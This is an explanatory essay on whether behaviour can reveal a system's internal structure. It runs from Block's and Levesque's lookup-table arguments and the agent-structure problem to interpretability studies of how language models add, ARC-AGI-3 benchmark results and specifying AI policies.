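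Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial table of 10²⁰ sums, about the most anyone could store in 2009, would contain the answer for a randomly chosen list with a probability of only 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table with the sums of all pairs of digits, and four procedures:

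1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Use procedure 1 to add one digit to a three-digit number, carrying where necessary.
3. Use procedure 2 twenty times to add up a column of digits and whatever carried over from the previous column.
4. Apply procedure 3 to the ten columns from right to left. Write down the last digit of each total and carry the rest, but write the last total in full.

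The table has a hundred entries, which the procedures reuse for all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque says that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

The abstract of *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* makes the stronger claim that even this simple behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities. The case against Book A is convincing, but the general claim is harder to establish because it has to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Levesque also considers a book with the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which has 10²⁰ entries. That book would still need a procedure for combining twenty numbers, and the sum of the first two may have eleven digits, which is too many to look up in the book.

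### Possible in principle and possible in our universe

Block and Levesque need different kinds of possibility because they draw different conclusions. Block attacks a definition of intelligence. A definition has to give the right answer in every case we can coherently describe, so an imaginary counterexample is enough, even if the universe has too few atoms to build it. Block speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that his tapes would fit inside a head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

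According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend the Turing test by reading Turing as claiming only that machines that do well in the test do in fact think. A machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim. The claim covers only our universe, but that is enough for a judge who wants to know whether the machine in the next room is intelligent.

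McDermott's estimate shows how unlikely a complete table is to refute this claim. If the judge may type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is around 10⁻³⁵ metres). Even at one reply per cubic Planck length, it could not hold a reply to every possible first message, let alone a tree that covers fifty exchanges and has more than 10^17,500 nodes.

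One could also build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. When Block presented an early version of his paper in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He adds that if a system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might pass a short test.

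In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the distinction between a lookup table and a computation. A table that stores replies for every possible conversation grows exponentially with the conversation's length, while a program that produces the same replies might grow only polynomially. Aaronson observes that if this is why the table has no mind, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth has metaphysical significance. He finds the idea interesting but doesn't endorse it.

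A limit on how much a machine's size may grow with the length of the conversation would not exclude every device that Block considers unintelligent. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of all the particles in a person's body and replies as that person would. It solves the same equations over and over, so its size need not grow. Block admits that his argument that this computer lacks intelligence is incomplete. But a machine that could converse for an hour on any subject might work this way, so we could infer from its size only that it is not a complete table.

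### Turning a program into a table

McDermott also argues that if the table could exist, and actors wrote Aunt Bertha's replies in advance, the judge would be talking to the actors after a delay. He begins with one actor who replies live, then imagines 10³⁶⁷ actors who each prepare a reply to one possible message, then enough actors to stay two messages ahead, and so on until they have recorded every reply before the test. He sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

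A program could produce the table instead. Suppose one accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, updates its stored beliefs, replies and waits for the next message. McDermott transforms this program step by step:

1. Add a variable for the time left, so that the program stops after an hour.
2. At the point where it reads a message, create a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible messages.
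3. In each branch, carry out in advance all the computation that depends on the message, and replace it with an instruction to print the reply. If the program needs a random number, choose one now.
4. Copy the instructions for reading the next message into each branch, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no branch has any time left.
5. Rearrange the branches into one long list, in which each entry tests for a particular sequence of messages.

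The result is Block's table. Programmers use some of the same techniques to make ordinary software faster, and none of the steps changes what the program does. McDermott can't find a step at which the program stops being intelligent, so he concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

This conclusion is doubtful, because a property can disappear gradually. Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, although no single grain makes the difference. McDermott's transformation also removes stored beliefs. The original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, once and uses it to answer every question about his name. In the table, "Herb" appears only as part of an enormous number of separate replies. Likewise, no row of the code-typing table contains the program's list of digits still to type.

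McDermott has a better argument that starts from the tree of replies. A diagram of the tree specifies which reply follows which message, but not how a machine gets from one node to the next. A machine needs only about seven kilobytes to record its position in a tree with 10^17,500 nodes. It could then compute its next position the way the model of Aunt Bertha does. A complete description of behaviour is therefore compatible with both a table and a mind.

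### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines the question as whether systems that behave like agents must have the internal structure of an agent, which usually includes some kind of search. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) considers a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. Wentworth wants a proof that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a search process.

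Alex Altair and six colleagues tried to make the question precise in 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes agent behaviour as steering the world towards some target, in many different environments, when it would otherwise have developed differently. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model that starts out uninformed and learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of the agent's values that determines which result the agent prefers.

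Altair imagines running every policy in some large class for T steps in every environment, then discarding those that perform badly. This would not guarantee that only policies with agent structure remain. For any policy that performs well, a table that lists the same action for every observation history performs equally well, even though it has no world model, planning module or values. The table is the standard counterexample because some table can meet any performance requirement that a policy can meet.

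Altair therefore adds a limit on description length. A full table grows exponentially with T, while a program that models the world and plans need not get longer. A fixed limit therefore excludes full tables once T is large enough, but may still admit the program. The theorem Altair hopes for would have the form

A(π) ≥ f(ℓ, T, δ).

Here A(π) is the amount of agent structure in policy π, ℓ is the limit on the policy's description length, and δ is the difference between its performance and the best possible. Ideally, the guaranteed amount of structure would approach the maximum as T grows and δ shrinks. The limit ℓ must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, since otherwise no policy within it would perform well. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms, including A, still lack definitions.

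A length limit excludes large tables but leaves short rules of thumb. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where an agent can always get out by keeping to the left-hand wall, without a map or a plan. Chapman's block-stacking circuit also works without predicting the results of its moves. Altair therefore calls for a more varied set of environments, in which no such rule works everywhere. Variety can also exclude tables, because any finite table may lack the right rows for some larger set of environments.

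Even a system that models and plans may not have separate parts for each. Alex Flint makes this point in a comment on Wentworth's post, using the example of a program that starts with an arbitrary plan and samples several possible models of the world. The program adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence, then repeats with new samples. Flint expects it to arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, but its memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs. Nobody has proved that the most efficient version of such a program has to separate modelling from planning, though Flint thinks such a proof would be very interesting.

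### Tables that agents made

Perhaps a table that behaves like an agent can only come from something with agent structure. Something has to find the right action for each row, and for a large table, searching with a model of the world may be the only practical way to do it. Block's programmers and McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha both fit this description. The programs that built the chess tablebases also used the rules of chess to search backwards from checkmate. On this view, agent-like behaviour implies agent structure somewhere in a system's history, though not necessarily in the system itself.

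Flint's other examples test this idea. One is a computer that runs a script to exploit a flaw in Linux and take over machines across the internet. The computer has no world model or plan, but the person who wrote the script had both. Another is a virus that makes a whole population cough. The virus was shaped by natural selection, which may or may not count as an agent. DNA is adapted to the world and so contains information about it, but selection involves no foresight beyond the next generation.

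A good table could also arise by chance, as in Block's cosmic accident, but the probability is tiny. Even for the ten-step agent with two observations and two actions, the chance that a random table matches a particular policy is 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁶. The reply is therefore plausible as a claim about which tables are likely to exist, but it is of limited use for prediction. If a table has no row for a situation, its response doesn't depend on how well its maker could have planned for that situation.

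### How long a table has to be

Any finite set of tests is compatible with a lookup table that contains exactly those answers. But the table gets longer with each new answer, while a program has a fixed length, so an observer who knows that length can rule out a table after enough tests. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, calculates how many tests this takes.

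Suppose the program has given the right outputs for D different inputs. A table of these pairs has 2D entries. The designer can replace each entry with a short codeword and add instructions for translating the codewords back. Let rᵢ be the number of times entry i occurs and lᵢ the length of its codeword in bits. The total length of the table is

L = Σ rᵢ · lᵢ.

The codewords can't all be very short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. A result called the Kraft–McMillan inequality states that any code with this property satisfies

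Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

A one-bit codeword uses up half of this allowance, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. In the shortest table, the codewords use all of it, since otherwise some could be shorter. To find the minimum of L under this constraint, Harwood uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard method that here requires

rᵢ = λ · ln 2 · 2^(−lᵢ)

for every entry, with the same constant λ. Adding up these equations gives 2D on the left and λ · ln 2 on the right, so 2^(−lᵢ) = rᵢ/2D. The best codeword length is therefore

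lᵢ = log₂(2D/rᵢ),

which means that common entries get short codewords. If pᵢ = rᵢ/2D is the fraction of the table that entry i makes up, the total length is

L = 2D · Σ pᵢ · log₂(1/pᵢ) = 2D · H.

H is the *entropy* of the entries, the average number of bits each one needs. If all entries are different, every rᵢ is 1 and the table takes 2D · log₂(2D) bits. The instructions for searching the table and translating the codewords would add to the program's length.

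Harwood's example is a program of 10,000 bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. With 501 pairs of distinct strings, the formula gives about 9,989 bits, so a table might still fit in the program. With 502 pairs, it gives about 10,011 bits, which is too many to fit.

An observer can rule out a table with fewer tests when the outputs vary. If the program answers only "yes" or "no", each equally often, the answers take two bits each, and the observer needs 792 tests instead of 502. For a program of a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, the observer needs more than 14 billion pairs even if all entries are different.

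### Tables that escape the bound

Some tables are shorter than the minimum given by Harwood's formula, which he calls a hard bound. His derivation assumes one code for the whole table. If inputs and outputs alternate, an entry's position determines which kind it is, so the program can use a separate code for each kind. With 512 pairs, nine bits are enough to number each input and nine to number each output, for a total of 9,216 bits. Harwood's formula gives 10,240. The saving is never more than one bit per entry, so the bound needs only a small correction. The observer needs 550 pairs to exclude a 10,000-bit table of this kind.

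A more serious problem is that a table need not store its inputs. If the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 511, the program can store the outputs in order and go directly to the right position. At nine bits each, the outputs take 4,608 bits, less than half of what the formula requires. In the Syzygy chess tables, the program similarly converts each board position into a number that gives the location of its entry. By Harwood's formula, the codewords alone for 420 trillion positions would take about 2.6 petabytes. The actual tables take up 18.4 terabytes, about 140 times less. Yet one can still point to the entry for any position, which was Harwood's reason for counting compressed tables as tables.

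A reader of Harwood's post raised this problem and added that a program could put the input through a hash function (a rule that turns any string into a number in a fixed range) and use the result as the position. Such a program would answer every input, whereas Harwood had assumed that a table would report an error for an input with no matching row. The reader suggested counting distinct outputs instead of tested pairs, and Harwood agreed that this number limits what one can conclude if any part of the program may use a table.

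The same reader thought that the number of possible inputs matters more than the number of tests. Levesque's calculation about partial tables shows why, provided the observer chooses the tests at random after the program is finished. A 10,000-bit program can't store more than 10,000 answers. If its task is to add zeros to any string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and the probability that it has stored the answer to a random one is less than 1 in 10²⁶. A single correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the program does more than retrieve stored outputs. For yes-or-no questions, a program that guesses is right half the time, so the observer needs more tests, but a hundred random ones are plenty.

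This method needs only a rough upper limit on the program's length, which physics provides for any real machine. If a table stored one sum on each of the 10¹⁰⁰ atoms that Levesque allows, the probability that it contained the answer to a random list of twenty ten-digit numbers would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, then, an observer can use behaviour and a modest assumption about size to rule out a pure table.

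### What remains after excluding a table

A program that is not a table may still contain one, as Book B does. Another reader of Harwood's post objected that nearly all real programs mix tables with computation, so which algorithm a program uses almost always matters more than whether it uses a table.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent uses a lookup table or a computation. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, two methods that produce the same sorted list by different steps. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring elements and swaps those in the wrong order, while quicksort divides the list into smaller and larger elements and sorts each part. An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell which method was used, but can usually find out by timing them on long lists.

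The program may also compute a different function from the one the observer has in mind. A short program could add a thousand zeros to every string of up to a million bits and erase anything longer. It would pass all 502 of Harwood's tests if the observer used only short strings. Ruling out a table shows that a program has some way of producing answers it doesn't store, but not that those answers will be right.

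Harwood replies that the distinction still helps with prediction. He imagines two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one because it has learned to compute the best response and the other because it has stored a table. They will behave differently on inputs that the table doesn't cover. He expects this to matter whenever the possible inputs far outnumber those a system could store, as they do for people and for language models.

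## Whether neural networks act as lookup tables

Critics of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes call them giant lookup tables. If they mean that a model stores a reply for every prompt, simple arithmetic shows that this is false. Weaker claims, that a model stores solved tasks or small procedures instead, are harder to settle.

### A language model as a policy

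A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network computes a score zᵢ, called a *logit*, for every token i in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(i | x₁, …, xₜ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Raising a token's logit by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other token. A short separate program picks a token according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

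The model and this program together implement a random policy. The actions are the tokens they produce, and the observations are whatever users or other programs add to the text. The history has to include the model's own past actions, because the observations alone don't determine random choices.

The text also serves as memory. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout a conversation, so anything the model carries over from one token to the next must be in the text or computable from it. To repeat a six-digit code, a model doesn't need the 1.2 million memory states of the code-typing controller, because the digits stay in the text and the model only has to work out which comes next. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a language model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on tapes, with the output text on one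 of the tapes. On this account, models do better when they write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) because they can use the intermediate results in later steps.

### How much a network can store

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A large model has perhaps 10¹² parameters. Even if each parameter could hold a complete reply, the model would cover only one prompt in 10⁴⁸⁸. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts remain. That is still far too many for the model to store a complete table, as was the case with Levesque's sums.

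A network can still contain smaller tables. Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between *attention* layers that move information between positions in the text and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) that process the information at each position. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) gives a method for building MLPs that store facts as pairs of keys and values. For some ways of encoding the entries, F facts take on the order of F log F bits, which matches the theoretical minimum. A billion facts would then take roughly 30 billion bits, or about 4 gigabytes. Models need some store of this kind because they can't calculate Bolivia's capital from the country's name.

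Simple rules about the preceding words also match many of a model's predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares transformers with rules based on which tokens followed similar strings in the training data. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the rules agreed with a model's most likely token up to 79 percent of the time. However, the method picks a suitable rule for each prediction only after the model has made it. The paper acknowledges that this describes the predictions without explaining why one rule fits rather than another.

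### A table of tasks

The economist Tom Cunningham claims in his unfinished essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) that a model can do only tasks "sufficiently similar" to ones in its training data. He thinks models have much more training data than people but are worse at generalising from it, so the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. His example is "chmess", a game like chess with slightly different rules. A typical person might play it somewhat worse than chess, while a typical model would play it far worse.

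Cunningham adds that a model can do a rare task if it can split it into common ones. Few people have asked a model to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, but each half of the request is ordinary. He also uses the theory to explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. These tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to include a rare one. If each part has a 1 percent chance of being too rare, a model would complete 90 percent of ten-part tasks but 37 percent of hundred-part tasks.

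A model can also fail at a long task that contains nothing rare. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, study tasks such as arithmetic, in which a model repeatedly processes a few kinds of symbols. They argue that small errors in the attention layers add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. One could compare the two explanations using tasks of equal length, some with familiar parts and others with unfamiliar ones. Cunningham's theory predicts a large difference in accuracy, while accumulated noise alone gives no reason to expect one.

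Other failures come from how a model receives its input. *Understanding LLM Failures* points out that dividing text into tokens hides individual characters, which makes it hard to count the letters in a word. More examples of counting questions might help a model work around this obstacle but would not remove it.

The theory's main weakness is the phrase "sufficiently similar". Unless someone can measure similarity before a test, any result can be explained afterward by saying that the task was or wasn't similar enough. Allowing models to split up tasks makes the theory more plausible but also weaker. For example, Levesque's pamphlet for adding twenty numbers uses only common steps, such as adding two digits, even though almost nobody has seen any particular list of twenty ten-digit numbers. A person who learns to follow the pamphlet would fit Cunningham's theory, but Levesque's point was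 that this person computes the answer instead of looking it up.

### A table of circuits

Another version of the lookup view, from March 2026, compares a language model to a lookup table whose entries are small circuits inside the network rather than replies. The circuits are shallow, meaning they perform few steps in sequence. They share neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*, and still work despite the noise this creates. Each circuit can use the outputs of others, and a quick preliminary computation selects which circuits to use.

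GPT-3, a model from 2020, is an example of how shallow such a network is. A single pass through it performs around 175 billion multiplications, but no chain of dependent steps is longer than roughly 8,000. Its layers are 12,288 numbers wide, adding that many numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, and each of its 96 layers contains about half a dozen such operations.

The view's proponent uses it to explain why current models can be so capable without pursuing goals relentlessly. These models often seem to try one strategy after another, without using the details of an earlier failure to develop a more complicated plan. If the number of circuits is limited, safety training might also be able to strengthen or weaken nearly all the relevant ones individually.

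There is some evidence that networks select circuits in this way. A reader of *Rotations in Superposition* cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found that models have internal signals for whether they recognise a name, and that these signals control whether they retrieve facts about it. The reader says that in the smallest version of GPT-2, a single neuron in the first layer is enough to recognise names, while the circuit that retrieves the facts is probably very complex.

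The proponent guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, though he calls this extremely speculative. Counting parameters gives a much lower limit for circuits that share no parts. In *Block structured computation in superposition*, a circuit with L layers of width d has about L(d² + d) parameters, and the network needs roughly as many parameters as all its circuits combined. A circuit with ten layers of width 16 has 2,720 parameters, so a trillion parameters could hold about 370 million such circuits. A network could hold more if the circuits shared parts, but then changing one circuit would also change others, and safety training could not treat them separately.

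### Long computations from shallow steps

Critics of the circuit view accept much of its description of neural networks but not its conclusions about what models can do. Engineers build computers from logic gates, which are as shallow as circuits can be. If a network can trigger one circuit after another, with each result determining which circuit runs next, its overall behaviour may be much more sophisticated than that of any single circuit.

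A chain of thought also removes the limit on depth. A model as deep as GPT-3 that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out up to 80 million steps in sequence, which is enough for some run-time planning. The proponent of the circuit view concedes that this complicates his account, but he considers the tokens a bottleneck. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, much less information than the thousands of numbers inside the network can hold.

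When the network processes a token, its attention layers can also read the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens, so it receives far more than 17 bits from earlier steps. But these results only pass from lower layers to higher ones. To continue a computation that has reached the top layer, the model has to write a token and start again at the bottom layer. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written tokens, although after writing 10,000 tokens the model can use up to 170,000 bits from them.

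A shallow network can do some long computations without a chain of thought by combining steps in pairs. Suppose a network has to determine which state a finite-state controller will be in after 1,024 observations. Each observation defines a table that gives the next state for every current state. The network can combine each pair of consecutive tables into one that covers both observations, then repeat the process on the 512 resulting tables. After ten rounds, a single table gives the final state for any starting state. This works well for a controller with three states, but not for the code-typing controller, because each table would have over a million entries.

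### Two accounts of addition

Adding small numbers is a good test case because size alone can't rule out a lookup table. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and their sums would fit into about 10 kilobytes. Finding out how a model adds them requires looking inside the network.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on problems in all four basic operations, such as 226 − 68. To find the important components of a network, they used *activation patching*, which means running the network on one problem with one component's activity replaced by its activity on another problem, then measuring how the probabilities of the two answers change. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96 percent of its performance. Only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent,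 mattered in each of the middle and late layers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each contributes a little to the right answer, and together they usually make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

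They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since it required an overlap of only 60 percent between the problems that activated a neuron and those the heuristic should cover. They also acknowledge that people defined the types. Their experiments with switching off neurons are stronger evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even at early stages of training.

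Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the networks represent each number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

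As *a* increases, the first quantity grows steadily, while the others move around four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to complete. The resulting curve is a generalised helix.

With this representation, a network can add two numbers by adding their rotations. To add 47 and 38 on the dial with ten steps, it rotates the dial by seven tenths of a turn and then by another eight tenths. The total, one and a half turns, puts the dial at 5, the last digit of 85. On the dial with a hundred steps, 0.47 and 0.38 of a turn add up to 0.85 of a turn, which is the position for 85. The number 185 has the same position on this dial, but the quantity that grows steadily is larger for 185 than for 85.

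To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the network's internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right sum by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the network's full representation of the right number. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

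They also traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention layers, mostly from the 9th to the 14th, bring the two helices to the last position in the text. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how the network combines the helices. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

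Neel Nanda and colleagues had proposed this rotation method in 2023 for a tiny transformer trained only on addition that wraps around after 113, as hours do after 12. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all others, but after much more training it suddenly began to solve those too. A network can therefore start out close to a lookup table and later learn a general method.

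### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies are compatible in most respects. They examined two of the same models, and both found that a small number of MLP neurons perform most of the computation. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 implements a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. It can respond this way only if its input contains information about the sum's last digit, which a dial with ten steps provides. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of the important neurons rose and fell with the two numbers and their sum, most often with the same four periods as the helix.

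The two groups disagree about whether this is all one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think these periodic features are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1, where the helix for the sum had a smaller effect. The question remains open because neither study isolated the step that combines the two numbers. The models' mistakes don't settle it either, since a noisy version of a correct algorithm also makes mistakes.

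Neither mechanism is a lookup table by Harwood's definition, because neither has a separate entry for each problem. Suppose ten neurons detect the last digit of a sum and twenty detect which group of ten it falls into (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on). These thirty neurons could identify the answers to all 10,000 problems. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that one model can use a hierarchy of mechanisms, from retrieving memorised fragments to much more sophisticated ones. Helices and heuristics both seem to belong in the middle of that hierarchy.

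These results also come from fairly small models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that receives each digit separately needs another method to combine them, and much larger models may have learned different algorithms. The studies show that training on ordinary text can produce something other than a lookup table, but they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 do arithmetic.

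### Games without instructions

Tests on unfamiliar tasks bear more directly on Cunningham's theory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI systems, presents 135 small games with unpublished rules. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours, which allows about 10⁴⁹³² possible grids, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt.

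The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games and to other games in the set. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a sensible use of description length, but the threshold is lenient. Even two identical games only just meet it, because one program is exactly half as long as two copies of it. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the test excludes little more than duplicates. It also can't measure how similar a game is to a model's training data.

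The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model receives

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, with more weight on later levels. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 percent. The foundation stops a model after five times the typical human number of actions, and a model that finished every level just before that limit would score only about 4 percent. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model failed to complete nearly every level.

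In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, and the other three scored 0.40 percent or less. The foundation considered this further evidence of a large gap between models and people. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", although they now learn patterns of reasoning as well as answers.

An experiment seemed to support this. Researchers built *harnesses*, programs that manage a model's inputs and outputs, around a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The model could evidently use a suitable strategy once people supplied it, but the strategy didn't carry over to every game.

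The scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.16 percent for the model of that name. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. A model that completed every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human baseline would get the same score. With another harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the text a model can see, Astra scored 99.9 percent. The difference illustrates that a model's memory is part of its policy, so the policy can change even if the network stays the same.

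### What a defender can still say

A defender of Cunningham's theory can reply that the games may have become familiar by September. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer has a model invent puzzles of a certain type, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. The foundation believes that something similar, whether intended or not, affected its two earlier sets of puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model used the right colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned the colour code.

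The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. Outsiders can't see Astra's training data, so they can't tell how much similar material it contained. But even if Astra had trained on thousands of other games, it would still have had to work out the rules of the private ones by generalising from related examples. Cunningham's theory allows for this kind of generalisation, but the phrase "lookup table" obscures it.

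A defender can also say that Astra broke each game down into familiar tasks, such as tracking an object, testing what a key does and remembering the result. This may well be true, but people probably solve the games in much the same way. The circuit view is even less affected, because it allows for long computations made of shallow steps. The rapid improvement does count against the prediction that models trained by current methods would keep failing at games designed to be new to them.

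Cunningham's theory would be testable if someone defined similarity in advance. Researchers with access to a model's training data could rank the 55 semi-private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models by similarity to that data. They could then check whether this ranking predicts the model's scores better than the games' difficulty for people does.

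## Specifying and checking an AI system's policy

A company that lets an AI system answer customers or steer a vehicle has to specify what the system should do, and then find out whether it does that. It can specify the policy it wants by giving examples, by writing a program, or by stating properties that every run must satisfy. For the code-typing agent, the specifications could look like this:

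| Specification | Code-typing agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | after 4, wait; after 4, 7, 0, 9, 9, 1 and a prompt, type 4 | every history not listed |
| Program | store each digit; at a prompt, type the oldest one and remove it | nothing |
| Property | never type a digit that isn't next in the code | when to type, if at all |

A program specifies an action for every row of the table, including rows its author never considered, so some of those actions may be wrong. The property in the last row is easier to get right, but it allows both the right key and waiting in each of the six million rows for typing, so an agent that waits forever also satisfies it. Developers therefore usually combine properties with examples or a program.

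A separate program can enforce some properties while the system runs. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written rules into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. A deterministic program checks each action against these permissions before the agent takes it. Engineers also call a set of permissions a "policy", although it only rules out actions and doesn't choose one. This enforcement works however the agent chooses its actions, but it depends on the translation, and a formal check can't show whether the permissions match what the original document's writer intended.

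### What examples leave open

Suppose there are M possible inputs and a developer gives the right action for D of them. The other M − D rows can each contain any of |A| actions, so

number of policies that fit the examples = |A|^(M − D).

For an agent with twenty yes-or-no sensors and two actions, the lookup table has 1,048,576 rows. A million examples, each covering a different row, leave 48,576 rows unspecified, so 2^48,576 policies are consistent with the examples, a number with 14,623 digits. For any row not covered by the examples, exactly half of these policies choose each action. The examples alone therefore give no reason to expect one action rather than the other.

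Which of these policies the system learns depends on the training method's bias, which depends on how the method represents policies. If the examples follow the odd-number rule, a method biased towards small circuits can find the 19-gate circuit and fill in the missing rows correctly. A method biased towards small decision trees will probably get many of those rows wrong, because no small tree computes this rule.

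A limit on description length reduces the number of examples a developer needs. Suppose the training method only considers policies with descriptions of at most 1,000 bits, of which there are fewer than 2^1,001. A policy that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs fits D randomly chosen examples with a probability below 0.99ᴰ. The probability that any such policy fits them all is therefore below

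2^1,001 · 0.99ᴰ,

which falls to 5 percent at about 70,000 examples. With that many, the developer can be 95 percent confident that every short policy that fits is right on at least 99 percent of inputs. For unrestricted tables the same calculation requires 72 million examples, far more than the table has rows. The guarantee is useful only if a good short policy exists and the training method can find it.

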